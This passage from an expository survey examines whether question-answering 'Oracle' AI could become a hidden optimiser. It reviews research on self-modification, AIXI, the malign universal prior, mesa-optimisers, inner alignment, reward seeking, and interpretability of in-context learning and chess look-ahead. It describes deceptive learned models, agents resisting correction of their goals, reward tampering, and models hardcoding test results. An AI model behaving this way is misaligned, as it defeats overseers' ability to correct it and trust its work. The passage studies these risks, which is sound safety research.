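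In Everitt and colleagues' model, every action has two parts. One affects the world, and the other sets the policy or utility function that the agent will use at the next step. An agent that does not modify itself selects its current policy again. Learning does not count as self-modification in this model, because a policy takes the whole history as its input. Everitt and colleagues point out that standard reinforcement learning algorithms therefore follow a single policy throughout, even though they respond differently to the same situation as their experience grows.

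They compare three ways in which a designer could have the agent evaluate its future:

| Agent | Utility function used to judge the future | Policy assumed for the future | Attitude to self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The future one | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The current one | The future one | Avoids harmful changes |

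Their example is a chess program that receives a reward between 0 and 1 at each step and discovers a bug in its text interface. Typing a certain command instead of a move replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose it values each step at 90% of the one before, and expects an average reward of 0.6 if it keeps playing properly. Playing on is then worth 0.6 / (1 − 0.9) = 6.

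The hedonistic agent judges the future by the utility function it will have then. Typing the command would give it a score of 1 at every step, worth 1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10, so the agent types it. The ignorant agent assumes that it will go on playing as it does now, whatever it types. It values both options at 6 and may type the command by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its altered self would have no reason to play well and might earn an average reward of only 0.1. That future is worth 1 by its current utility function, so it does not type the command.

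Everitt and colleagues prove the general result for each type of agent. Setting utility to its maximum is always optimal for a hedonistic agent. Self-modification doesn't change an ignorant agent's estimate of value, so the agent may damage itself. Every policy that a realistic agent adopts will choose actions as well as its original policy would have, judged by its original utility function. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown the weaker result that an agent never changes its utility function if it modifies itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues' theorem also covers agents that break ties arbitrarily.

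The theorem assumes that the agent knows exactly what each self-modification would do, which is a strong assumption for a real system. It also doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating. The realistic chess agent won't alter its utility function, but it might alter the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

The realistic agent is the most instructive for an Oracle. Locking an Oracle's code would stop it from rewriting its utility function to be easier to satisfy, as the hedonistic agent does, or from changing itself by accident, as the ignorant agent might. But the realistic agent largely locks its own code and still optimises as hard as ever. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also turn off its ability to learn new values or explore, if either would lower its expected score.

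### Printing AIXI's policy

Karnofsky thought AIXI's exact definition could make the tool debate more precise. In the comments on *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, he imagined that somebody had found an efficient approximation to AIXI. A fixed program would use Hutter's equation to compute the best policy, then display that policy without carrying it out. It would use AIXI's own probabilities to answer users' questions about the policy.

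This removes AIXI's last step, in which the agent acts, but keeps the maximisation. Yudkowsky objected that AIXI maximises the wrong thing. Its reward is part of its input. A programmer could replace the reward with another score calculated from the input, but the equation has no place for a goal about the outside world. Someone who wants to reach the airport, for example, would have to specify which camera images count as having arrived. A plan to hold a photograph of the terminal in front of the lens would satisfy that criterion just as well as a plan to drive there.

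A programmer can't easily fix this by pointing to the airport inside AIXI's model of the world, because AIXI has a vast collection of programs instead of a single model. All that these programs have in common is that they predict the next input. One might calculate with atoms, another with quantum fields, and another with something no human has thought of. Yudkowsky illustrated the difficulty with the Game of Life, a simulated grid in which cells switch on and off by simple rules and small patterns called gliders travel across it. He said nobody knew how, even with unlimited computing power, to specify a system that would work out for itself what such a world consisted of and still reliably aim to make gliders.

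The printer has the same problem. An AIXI policy is a list of output signals for each possible history of inputs, and nothing in it is labelled "airport" or "user". Yudkowsky thought it would be impossible to print the policy in readable form. He also thought that AIXI, if run, would kill its users and seize control of its reward. He wrote that Hutter had come to see this after discussions with the institute's staff. The printer would compute the same plan, so people reading its output would need to recognise a takeover in a table of signals.

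Karnofsky replied that he wasn't recommending AIXI as a way to build AI, and returned to his example of Google Maps, which also works from limited inputs. Yudkowsky agreed that other designs don't necessarily share AIXI's difficulties. He had only meant that AIXI could not express what Karnofsky wanted.

Yudkowsky was right on that narrower point. Google Maps is easy to display because its programmers decided in advance that it would represent roads and junctions. AIXI is general because nobody decides in advance what it will represent. A neural network that forms its own internal representations is more like AIXI in this respect, although researchers can at least examine its internals to study what it has learned.

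### Could the predictor contain an optimiser?

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued about what to do with AIXI's predictions, and neither questioned the predictor. In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that a universal predictor might itself be dangerous, because some of the programs it weighs could contain intelligent beings with goals of their own.

Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* gives a fuller version of the argument. A very short program can simulate a whole universe, because simple laws can produce complicated results. Xu guesses that the rules of the Game of Life, a starting pattern that eventually leads to intelligent life, and a method for reading bits off the grid might take about 16 bytes in total, with a range of 10 to 1,000. Intelligent beings in such a universe might discover how simple its laws are and conclude that their universe appears in the universal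 prior. They might then look for other universes where people use that prior to make important decisions.

The beings could simulate such a decision-maker's world, work out what data the predictor there is receiving, and make the readable part of their own universe show the same bits. Their program would then predict the data correctly and keep its weight. At a crucial moment they could show a different bit. For instance, if the decision was about which software to write next, they might steer it towards software that served their interests.

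A program containing a whole civilisation could be a short description of camera data from Earth, odd as that seems. Xu compares this to an awkward version of Python in which programmers have to type every letter and digit ten times, except inside quotation marks. The shortest way to write a long program in this language is to use one command, `exec`, with each letter typed ten times, and give it the rest as ordinary Python in quotation marks. Similarly, the shortest description of our data might work by simulating another universe with simpler laws.

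Solomonoff's bound on total error doesn't rule this out. Assigning zero probability to a bit that was certain to come adds 1 to the total. For a 1,000-bit source, the bound allows 346 such errors and doesn't restrict when they occur. A program that predicts with certainty loses all its weight after one wrong bit, but the beings might need only one error in the right place.

The bound does show why weight matters. In the three-program example, the last program matched the alternating one for four bits and then departed from it. With 20% of the weight, it could shift the fifth prediction by only 20 percentage points, which adds 0.04 to the total if the alternating program is correct. Beings in a simulated universe can control a decision only if their programs have a large share of the weight when the decision is made.

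One might expect their share to be small, because a program that predicts well and then deviates needs extra bits to say when to deviate. The third program, for example, is longer than the alternating one. Xu replies that the simulated universe's program doesn't need these extra bits, because the beings work out the plan for themselves.

Michael Cohen, an AI researcher, disputed other parts of the argument. In the comments under his *Response to what does the universal prior actually look like*, he argued that the beings could not know which part of their universe the program reads off. He imagined a machine with 80 output instructions, each of which could take one of three forms. That makes 3⁸⁰ possibilities, or more than 10³⁸, and however intelligent the beings are, they can only guess which is correct, because they cannot find out by observation.

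Christiano answered that honest programs have a similar handicap. A program that simulates our universe still needs a complicated rule to find one camera on Earth. The beings could aim at many simple rules at once, for example by controlling the most energetic events in their universe. He thought the rules they could control would together have much more weight than the rules that happened to pick out a given camera.

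Cohen returned to the question with Hutter in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, which calls Christiano's idea the Cartesian demon argument, after Descartes' worry that a demon might be staging everything he saw. In Christiano's account, the beings pick a world at random from those that are important and open to manipulation, then broadcast data from it. Cohen and Hutter ask why a predictor would not favour a program that samples from the same collection of worlds directly, without the beings. Either program has to pick out Earth and then the place on Earth where the data come from, so the beings gain no advantage there. The beings also have to be willing to spend resources on a scheme whose success they could never verify. Cohen and Hutter add that if the explanation with the beings were simpler, we should believe that a demon is feeding us our experience.

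This is a serious objection, but it depends on comparing the lengths of two programs, which nobody knows how to do. The direct program must specify what counts as an important and manipulable world, while the other program needs only the laws of a universe whose inhabitants work this out. Xu's Python example shows that a roundabout program can be shorter than a direct one. The lengths also depend on the choice of computer, and no general method can find the shortest program for a given output. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself considers the argument only possibly correct for the AI systems that people will actually build.

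A more practical difficulty is that those systems cannot use the universal prior. *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* points out that beings inside a computable universe can't calculate it either, so they would have to search for people who use some workable substitute. Such a substitute would favour programs that run quickly, so a program that simulates billions of years of irrelevant galaxies before it prints a bit would have almost no weight, however short it was.

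A commenter there replied that the beings would not need to copy the whole predictor, just as one of ten experts advising a government can often guess how officials decide whom to trust without reproducing the whole government. The commenter accepted that a prediction method that made perfect use of its computing time would leave no room for manipulation, but doubted that real methods come close. The post's author answered that an idealisation can be wrong about the main effect as well as the details. For example, engineers who ignore the thin layer of slow air next to an aeroplane's wing get the forces on the wing badly wrong.

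The author's side of this exchange is stronger for present-day neural networks. A forward pass performs far too few calculations to simulate the history of a universe. Gradient descent adjusts one network's weights step by step rather than comparing all possible programs, so it may never find a short program of the kind Christiano describes. A search for accurate predictors might still select one that runs a search of its own. The commenter suggested that anyone interested in practical algorithms should look at the mesa-optimisers described by Hubinger and colleagues, which would not need to simulate a universe.

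## Why might training produce a model that runs its own search?

Looking a few moves ahead in chess takes far less computing power than simulating a universe. In 2019 Hubinger and colleagues argued that gradient descent might build a similarly modest search into a network, even if no programmer had written one. Most later work on such learned optimisers, called mesa-optimisers, starts from their argument. The argument matters for Oracles because a developer who deliberately leaves out a planner might get one anyway. Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, but thought that any sufficiently expressive learned system could end up optimising. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), a teaching text, applies the argument to next-word prediction, the task on which developers first train a language model.

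### Selecting in training or at run time

Doing well at a task requires narrowing a huge number of possible behaviours down to a few good ones. Training can do this by tuning the weights until the model responds well to the situations in the training data. The trained model can also do it as it runs, by generating options for the situation at hand and comparing them.

A short set of rules plays noughts and crosses perfectly, so a network that learns the game gains nothing from search. Chess has far too many positions for a short set of rules to play it perfectly. The best chess programs of 2019 combined a learned judgement of positions with a hand-written tree search. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-written search would plausibly have to learn something like one, given realistic limits on computing power.

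They also gave a reason why most networks of the time probably did not search. Developers spent far more computation on training a model than on running it, so it was more efficient to do the selecting during training. This reason is weaker now that many language models write out long reasoning before they answer.

Hubinger and colleagues turned the trade-off into a toy model. Suppose that training can supply P bits of selection, counted as in Yudkowsky's measure. There are N kinds of task, and each requires completely different behaviour. Training can spend f(x) bits on building a search procedure that contributes x bits to every task at run time. It spreads the remaining P − f(x) bits evenly over the N kinds of task, so each task receives

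total selection = (P − f(x)) / N + x, with f(x) at most P.

Hubinger and colleagues assume that training settles on the x that makes this total largest, and they leave f unspecified. If, for illustration, P = 1,000 and f(x) = x², each extra bit of search takes more training than the last. The slope of the total is then 1 − 2x/N, which is zero at x = N/2. Search can't exceed √1,000, or about 31.6 bits, because that much search uses up all the training.

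| Kinds of task (N) | Best x | Tuning left per task | Total | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 | 100 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 | 20 |
| 1,000 | 31.6 | 0 | 31.6 | 1 |

With 10 kinds of task, search hardly matters. Using 25 bits of training to build the search reduces the tuning for each task from 100 bits to 97.5, and the search adds 5 bits at run time, for a total of 102.5. With 1,000 kinds of task, training alone provides one bit per task, which is enough to rule out half of the options. If all the training goes into building the search, the model can pick out one option in about three billion.

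This result depends mostly on the assumption that the tasks have nothing in common. If a tenth of the tuning helps with every task and only the rest has to be divided, the best x at N = 1,000 falls from 31.6 to about 5. Real tasks have a lot in common. A model that has learned English grammar can use it in answers about cookery and tax law.

The model also assumes that f(x) does not depend on N, so training only has to find one search procedure, which can be used everywhere. Hubinger and colleagues defend this by saying that optimisation looks much the same in any environment, though they accept that this is only roughly true. If training had to use the full x bits on a separate search procedure for each kind of task, the best x would be half a bit, however many kinds there were. The toy model therefore gives a reason to expect more search as tasks become more varied, but not a way to estimate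 how much a real network would do.

### What favours search, and what works against it

Hubinger and colleagues thought several conditions would favour search, including variety and pressure for short descriptions. If the whole training set were one long maze, a general method for solving mazes would be much shorter than a list of every turn. Training that strongly favoured short descriptions might therefore produce a general maze solver from that one example. Neural network training has some bias towards simple functions, but it sets every weight directly. Evolution could shape the brain only through instructions encoded in DNA, so the pressure to compress may have been much greater in human evolution.

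Memory also helps, because a system that can store intermediate results can carry out a longer calculation. In 2019 the obvious example was a recurrent network, which passes some of its internal state from one step to the next. A present-day language model can use its own earlier output as memory.

Modelling humans seems to be the condition most relevant to Oracles. People often choose by comparing options, so a system that predicts them accurately may have to reproduce some of that process. Hubinger and colleagues thought such a system could probably reuse the process to do its own optimisation. An Oracle trained on human writing gets a lot of practice at predicting people. Still, a network could represent a chess player's plans only to predict the player's next move, and it would have to change further before those plans determined its own aims.

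Limits on running time make training less likely to produce a model that runs its own search, since a search that has to finish quickly can't compare many options. Narrow tasks also make this less likely, and developers could keep tasks narrow by training a separate system for each service instead of a single system for everything.

Gradient descent may also be unable to reach a search procedure that would work well, because each small step has to reduce the error, at least approximately, and part of a search procedure may be useless on its own. A network that generates possible chess moves but cannot compare them plays no better than before, so training would not strengthen its move generation while the comparison was missing. Larger networks have more possible routes to a working search, but nobody has shown in general when such a route exists.

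An Oracle that answers questions on any topic meets most of the conditions that favour search. Its tasks are varied, its training data come from people, and it may write thousands of words before answering. A system that only forecasts tomorrow's rainfall meets far fewer of them, even if its outputs are restricted in the same way.

### The smallest circuit

If limits on running time discourage search, a strict enough limit might rule it out. Christiano conjectured that the fastest way to solve a problem never involves deception. By deception he meant, roughly, that a program with its own aim performs well in training so that people will use it, and then does something else. Such a program has to spend time checking whether training is over, so one that only solved the problem could finish sooner.

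Hubinger and colleagues made a related conjecture, which they called speculative, about Boolean circuits (networks of logic gates without loops). They suggested that neither the circuit with the fewest gates nor the one with the shortest chain of gates could be a mesa-optimiser.

Later that year, in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger argued against Christiano's version. A circuit might face many tasks that each supply some labelled pictures and ask for the label of a new one. It could store every answer in a table, but the table would grow with each task. With enough tasks, the circuit would be smaller if it instead contained a learning algorithm, which would train a small inner model on the labelled pictures and then run it on the new one.

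The smallest circuit has no wasted parts, but the inner model it produces may have many, because the quickest way to find a good model doesn't generally find the one that runs fastest. If the learning algorithm produces a deceptive inner model on even one of the tasks, the smallest circuit will behave deceptively on that task. Hubinger then combined all the tasks into a single large one, to show that the smallest circuit that solves one task could also be deceptive.

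In the comments, a critic asked why the fastest program would learn anything, when it could contain the finished answers or very good heuristics. Hubinger gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, and argued that with enough such functions, it is hard to see what would be faster than a method like gradient descent. The critic accepted that a table of answers would be impractical but still expected direct heuristics to be fastest. Another commenter pointed out that the proof never uses the assumption that the circuit searches. On this reading, Hubinger had shown that the questions about many tasks and about a single task are equivalent, but had answered neither.

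The argument assumes that the smallest circuit for some set of tasks runs a learning algorithm, and that this algorithm sometimes produces a deceptive model. The first assumption alone would contradict the 2019 conjecture as worded, because a learning algorithm is an optimiser. Hubinger concluded that a penalty on running time could not be the whole solution, though it might still be part of one. The example also affects the case for fixed code, because the circuit can train a new model each time it runs even though its gates never change. An inspector who had checked the circuit would not have checked those models.

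### The red door

If training does produce a search, the programmers don't write the criterion it uses, and that criterion may differ from the one they intended. Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this risk with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes. During training it gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise, and every door happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things therefore earn the same reward in training.

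Suppose that someone puts the agent in a maze where the doors are blue and some other objects are red. It may head for a blue door or get lost. More worryingly, it may navigate to the red objects just as skilfully as it used to navigate to the doors. In that case the base objective was to reach a door, as the programmers intended, and the mesa-objective was to reach something red.

The inner alignment problem, as Hubinger and colleagues call it, is the task of making these two objectives agree. They distinguish it from outer alignment, which means choosing a base objective that captures what people want. Karnofsky and Yudkowsky argued mostly about the outer problem, and assumed the program would use whatever scoring rule it was given.

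An Oracle could also learn a goal that matches the intended one in training but differs from it later. Suppose human graders reward its answers in training and can check all of them. The criteria "is true" and "will convince the graders" then favour the same answers. They differ on questions whose answers nobody can check, which are the questions people most want an Oracle to answer.

Blue doors in some of the training mazes would expose the agent that likes red things, but varied examples don't always help. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a button that turns on a lamp after ten seconds, where nothing else can turn the lamp on. The agent gets its reward for the light. An agent that maximises light and one that maximises button presses would both press the button as often as they can. Because of the delay, the timing of the reward shows that it is for the light and not the press. But training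 selects agents by their behaviour, which is identical here, so it can't favour the one with the right objective.

A convenient substitute may have an advantage over the intended objective because it can take less reasoning to pursue. A child who dislikes pain avoids stubbing its toe on a table leg. If the child cared only about spreading its genes, it would first have to work out that a stubbed toe might slightly reduce its chances of having children twenty years later. A penalty on running time could therefore make the searches that do appear more likely to use a substitute, while making learned search less common.

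A false belief can also hide a bad objective. Hubinger and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that aims to reduce the total amount of stuff in existence and wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed. It cleans well until it learns enough physics to correct that belief. A model with fixed weights might change in a similar way just by reading the relevant fact in its context.

*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) uses "inner misalignment" more broadly, for any gap between the best possible solution for a training objective and the model that training produces. It lists three causes: a network that can't represent the best solution, limited data, and a training process that stops before it has found the best weights. Under this definition, a rainfall forecaster that makes errors is misaligned even if it has no objective. The narrower meaning is more useful for Oracles, because errors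 and the skilful pursuit of a wrong objective call for different precautions.

### Would heuristics do the job instead?

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (Ivan Vendrov, 2022) challenged the argument from short descriptions. Human programmers like short programs, and the shortest program for a task is often a crude search. Bogosort, an extreme case, shuffles a list at random until it is in order. It takes only a few lines to write, but a list of 20 items has more than two billion billion possible orders.

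Gradient descent looks for the weights that give the best answers within fixed limits on computation and memory, rather than for short programs. Vendrov imagined a network that can take at most 50 steps in sequence, perform 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and keep 100 kilobytes of intermediate results. Any computation that this network uses to compare options is unavailable for rules that lead straight to a good one. Vendrov therefore expected a large collection of heuristics to be more likely than a search.

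He made an exception for domains with few regularities to exploit, such as randomly generated mazes. *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a result that fits this exception. Models trained to write out the steps of a search solved mazes better than models trained to give the route directly, and their lead grew with maze size. But the training data contained worked examples of search, so the result shows that search is useful there without showing that a network would learn to search on its own.

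John Wentworth, another safety researcher, replied that Vendrov had overestimated how much computation search needs. Good searches break a problem into smaller ones and use heuristics that work for many kinds of problem, and they rarely try every option, so a network might learn search and heuristics together. Vendrov's limit on computation is also less restrictive than it was in 2022, since models that write out long working can do more computation with every forward pass. His objection is still strong for a network that has to answer in a single pass.

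Vendrov suggested that an agent trained entirely by gradient descent might be safer in practice than a tool that writes C code to solve whatever problem a user describes. This reverses Karnofsky's view that tools are safer than agents. The code would probably contain the explicit search and simple objective that human programmers favour, whereas the agent might consist of heuristics that behave more predictably in unfamiliar situations. He called this speculative.

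Vendrov and Wentworth also meant different things by "search". Vendrov counted a process as search if it evaluates many candidates and returns the best. Wentworth included any general method that accepts a wide range of objectives and returns something that scores well. A person working on a hard problem may consider only a few dozen possible solutions and spend most of the time on analogies and smaller problems. Vendrov would not call this very search-like, while Wentworth regarded it as search at its most advanced.

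In *Selection vs Control* (2019), Abram Demski pointed out that the definition used by Hubinger and colleagues covers selection, in which a process generates options and evaluates them, but not control, in which a system steers towards a target as it goes, like a thermostat. Either can produce the failure in the maze. An agent that always turns towards the nearest red thing walks past the blue door without comparing any plans. Proving that an Oracle contained no search would therefore rule out one way of pursuing a wrong target, but a bundle of heuristics could still pursue one.

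### Does a model trained on reward seek reward?

A separate objection is that the learned criterion need not be reward. Alex Turner's 2022 essay "Reward is not the optimization target" disputes the assumption that a system trained by reinforcement learning will want reward and will seize control of its reward signal if it can. Reward is a number that the training program uses to adjust the weights, and it strengthens whatever computations led to it. If a robot gets a reward for putting rubbish in a bin, those computations will mostly be about recognising rubbish and moving an arm, and they need not represent the reward at all. A robot that aimed to tidy up would also have a reason not to tamper with its reward, because tampering might train it to stop tidying.

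The trained agent in the red door example also lacks the objective that its programmers scored it on. Neither supporters nor critics of Oracle AI can conclude that an Oracle seeks accuracy just because developers trained it to predict accurately, let alone that it would take over computers to become more accurate. They also can't conclude that accuracy is the only thing it seeks.

The objection doesn't apply to every design. AIXI maximises expected reward by definition, and Turner's argument was about policy gradient methods, which adjust a network towards actions that earned reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about Turner's essay, reports that the writer gwern replied that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

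Language models sometimes cheat on programming tasks, for example by writing the expected test results into the code, and this has given people a new reason to doubt Turner. In *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner replied that these models find unintended ways to satisfy a task's specification, which differs from pursuing the reward signal for its own sake. He cited an experiment in which Anthropic gradually trained a model towards editing its own reward function, and the model did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he also considered reward-seeking more likely than he had in 2022, because language models are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, and reinforcement learning could strengthen their existing thoughts about it.

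One commenter thought the distinction made little practical difference, because a model that will do almost anything to make a task count as solved could be dangerous for much the same reasons as one that pursues the reward itself. Another replied that the distinction affects the choice of precautions. If a model pursued the reward signal, developers would have less reason to worry about inner alignment and more reason to make the reward function tamper-proof.

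Researchers in 2025 and 2026 have tried to work out when training would favour a general motive over a collection of narrow ones. In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris identify three kinds of model that could get top scores in training. One seeks reward or something closely tied to it. Another has a long-term goal and performs well because doing so helps it get deployed. The third is a "kludge" of narrow drives that together produce the right behaviour. Mallen and Shlegeris use "motivation" to summarise how a model behaves, and do not claim that any part of the network contains it.

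Varied training may favour a general motive over a kludge of narrow drives. When a model meets a new kind of task, it may have no suitable narrow drive but still be able to work out what would score well. Training then strengthens the general motive that led it to work this out. But if developers use only a few kinds of reward function, a few drives could be enough. Narrow drives are also faster to run, though a general motive may take fewer parameters to represent.

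*Physics of RL*, a 2026 essay, models the effect of variety mathematically. It sorts an AI model's attempts at each task into those that involve reasoning about reward, or reward-seeking, and those that don't. Both approaches can eventually reach a perfect score, and each improves faster the more the AI model uses it. Practice on one task also carries over to others. In simulations, reward-seeking came to dominate once there were enough different tasks, even if it was rare at the start. The rarer it was, the more tasks this took.

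The number of tasks plays a similar role to N in the 2019 model, and the result again depends on how well the general method transfers. The simulations assume that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as narrow skills do. They also assume that practising narrow skills does not improve the reward-seeking method, an assumption the essay calls unrealistic. The essay proposes experiments on language models to measure these quantities.

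In a 2026 follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, Mallen stressed that models that behave the same in training can behave very differently in deployment. He also said that his account omits an important possibility, that an AI's motives may change as it reflects on them. He expected this to happen during deployment, particularly as AI systems get better memories and communicate more with one another. Neither development requires changing the weights.

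## Do networks with fixed weights learn, look ahead or plan?

Researchers can test these arguments by examining trained networks. They have found networks that, with fixed weights, fit a rule to examples in the input, look several moves ahead in chess, choose between paths in a puzzle game, and prepare for a rhyme before writing it. These abilities differ in how closely they resemble the planner that worries critics of Oracle AI. A network stores a plan if its activations represent a later step and this affects what it does now. It looks ahead along one line if it works out the consequences of a single sequence of steps. It compares options by a criterion if it represents several and chooses between them by how well each scores. The resemblance also depends on whether the criterion concerns a text, a game or the outside world.

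### Learning from examples in the input

Suppose a user labels a few customer reviews "blue" if they are friendly and "green" if they are angry. A language model can usually label the next review correctly, although its weights have not changed. Researchers call this in-context learning.

Most language models are transformers, a type of network in which attention layers move information between tokens. An attention layer uses its weights to compute a query, a key and a value for each token, each of which is a list of numbers. To update a token, it multiplies that token's query by the other tokens' keys to get a score for each, then adds up their values in proportion to the scores. Standard transformers first apply a function called softmax, which makes the scores positive and makes them sum to one. Linear attention skips this step, which simplifies the mathematics.

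Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, showed that a single linear attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent. Suppose the input gives two examples of an unknown rule, in which x = 1 goes with y = 2 and x = 2 goes with y = 4, and then asks for y when x = 3. A programmer could fit a rule of the form y = Wx by reducing the error

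L(W) = 1/(2N) · Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where N is the number of examples. One step of gradient descent with step size η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) · Σ (W·xᵢ − yᵢ)·xᵢ.

If W starts at 0 and the step size is 0.2, W changes by 0.1 × (2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = 1. The fitted rule is now y = x, which predicts 3 for the new input.

An attention layer can get the same answer without ever writing down W. It uses the new x as the query, the examples' x as keys and their y as values, and multiplies the total by 0.1:

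0.1 × [2 × (1 × 3) + 4 × (2 × 3)] = 0.1 × (6 + 24) = 3.

This is the same sum in a different order. The layer also subtracts the new rule's prediction from each example's answer, which leaves 1 and 2 in place of 2 and 4. A second layer with the same weights then adds 0.1 × (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) = 1.5 and brings the prediction to 4.5, just as a second step of gradient descent would. Further layers bring the prediction closer to the correct answer, 6, and the whole process changes only the activations.

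To see whether training would find this solution, von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear attention layers on random problems of the same kind. Each problem had a new rule and ten examples, and each input was a list of ten numbers. The trained layer's predictions almost exactly matched those of one step of gradient descent, and its error still matched when the inputs were scaled differently than in training. Mixing the trained weights with the hand-built ones left the error unchanged. Networks with several layers did better than plain gradient descent because they also learned to transform the inputs in a way that speeds up the fitting.

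These networks had been trained specifically to learn from examples, so it is not very surprising that they contained a learning algorithm. In a follow-up paper, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023), von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues trained transformers only to predict the next observation in a sequence. Fitting a rule to such a sequence requires pairs of neighbouring observations, but each token contained only one observation. The researchers therefore expected the first layer to copy each observation into the token after it.

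They checked this with a probe, a small separate model trained to read a particular piece of information from a network's activations. After the first layer, a probe could recover the previous observation from the current token almost perfectly. They also found that later layers used these pairs of consecutive observations to improve the prediction by a form of gradient descent. The same mechanism let the networks learn new tasks from demonstrations in the input.

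Whether training finds this solution depends on the data. In *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analysed a single linear attention layer that learns to predict sequences in which each element is the previous one multiplied by a hidden matrix. They proved that the trained layer performs exactly one step of gradient descent if its initial weights have a simple diagonal form and the first element of the sequence meets certain conditions. The conditions on the first element hold, for example, if its coordinates are independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero. They also proved that for other data, the trained layer will generally not perform plain gradient descent.

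Even a layer that does perform the step may predict badly. The sequences 1, −1, 1, −1 and 2, −2, 2, −2 follow the same rule, W = −1. One step from W = 0 sets W to the step size times the average product of neighbouring elements. That average is −1 in the first sequence and −4 in the second, so reaching W = −1 takes a step size of 1 for the first and 1/4 for the second, but the layer's fixed weights allow only one step size. Zheng and colleagues proved that the layer can't recover the true rule if the first element comes from a standard normal distribution, which makes the sequences differ in scale.

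It remains unclear how far large language models learn from examples in this way. The evidence for gradient descent comes mainly from synthetic data, and von Oswald and colleagues expected their first results to explain only a limited part of a complex process. One rival explanation involves induction heads, circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came after it. Another is that the model identifies which topic from its training data the examples belong to. With the customer reviews, for instance, a model can already distinguish friendly reviews from angry ones and only has to infer which colour goes with each kind.

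Von Oswald and colleagues call the learned algorithm a mesa-optimiser. It searches over hypotheses, and its only criterion is their error on numbers already in the input. It does not store a plan or compare the effects of different answers. Still, someone who tests an Oracle and then freezes its weights has not tested everything it may later learn from its input.

### Looking ahead in chess

The chess engine Leela Chess Zero offers a partial test of Hubinger and colleagues' suggestion that a strong chess network would have to learn something like search. The engine combines a neural network with a hand-written tree search, but the network can also play alone, picking each move in a single forward pass. Playing this way, it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Developers trained the network to predict which moves the tree search would favour, so it is a predictor that learned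 from a planner's choices.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) searched inside this network for signs of look-ahead. The network has 15 layers and keeps separate activations for each of the board's 64 squares, which makes it easier to interpret. They selected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solves but a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. The researchers count each side's moves separately, so the rook's move is the third.

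A probe could identify the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy. The same kind of probe reached only 15% on a copy of the network with random weights, so the probe wasn't solving the puzzles by itself. But a probe shows only that a network contains information, and the network might compute the third move without ever using it.

To find out whether it does, researchers have to change something inside the network and see what happens to the output. This is called a causal intervention. Jenner and colleagues used a kind called activation patching. They made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, and ran the network on both versions. They then reran it on the original board, but replaced the activations for one square at one layer with those from the altered board. If the network now gives the correct move a much lower probability, the original activations contained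 information that it needed.

They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to the correct move. Patching the third move's landing square in layer 10 reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, which would lower a probability of 50% to 13%. They then took the largest effect in each puzzle from patching any other square, except the square they had altered and the one where the first move lands. These largest effects averaged only 0.55, which would lower 50% to about 37%.

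They also used ablation, which sets part of a network to zero. An attention layer contains several attention heads, each with its own scores, and one head in layer 12 often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Removing the single score responsible for this, out of about 1.5 million in the network, reduced the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Other heads follow how knights, bishops and rooks move. When the researchers stopped the heads for the relevant piece from taking information out of the third move's square, the log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles they tested. The network therefore seems to work out what the piece could do once it arrived there.

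This is strong evidence of look-ahead along one line, within a game and towards that game's goals. It also weakens Vendrov's argument that search takes too much computation for a network that must answer in a single pass, since 15 layers are enough for a short look-ahead. But Jenner and colleagues did not test whether the network compares different lines. They also chose positions that were likely to require look-ahead, and chess may favour it more than most tasks do.

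Cruz (2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. The count includes the opponent's replies, so the seventh move is the player's own fourth. A probe could still find some information about the seventh move, but far less than about the third, and Cruz thinks the seventh is close to the network's limit. The head that carried information back from the third move also seemed to do so from later ones. This suggests that the network can reuse one mechanism at different distances, although the mechanism worked for some patterns of moves and not for others.

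Cruz also studied 609 puzzles with two good lines of play, in which the network gave each first move a probability of around one half. Patching the square of the third move in one line often made the network more likely to start the other line. This would be hard to explain if the network considered only the line it was going to play, so it seems to weigh at least two options. However, nobody has found where it scores each line and selects the higher-scoring one, and Cruz could not rule out that the network uses sophisticated pattern matching instead of true planning.

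### Finding the right move and playing another

A network may also look ahead successfully and then not use the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied the same chess network's final output step to the activations of earlier layers, to see which move the network would have chosen if it had stopped there. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an intermediate layer gave the correct move but the final output was a different one.

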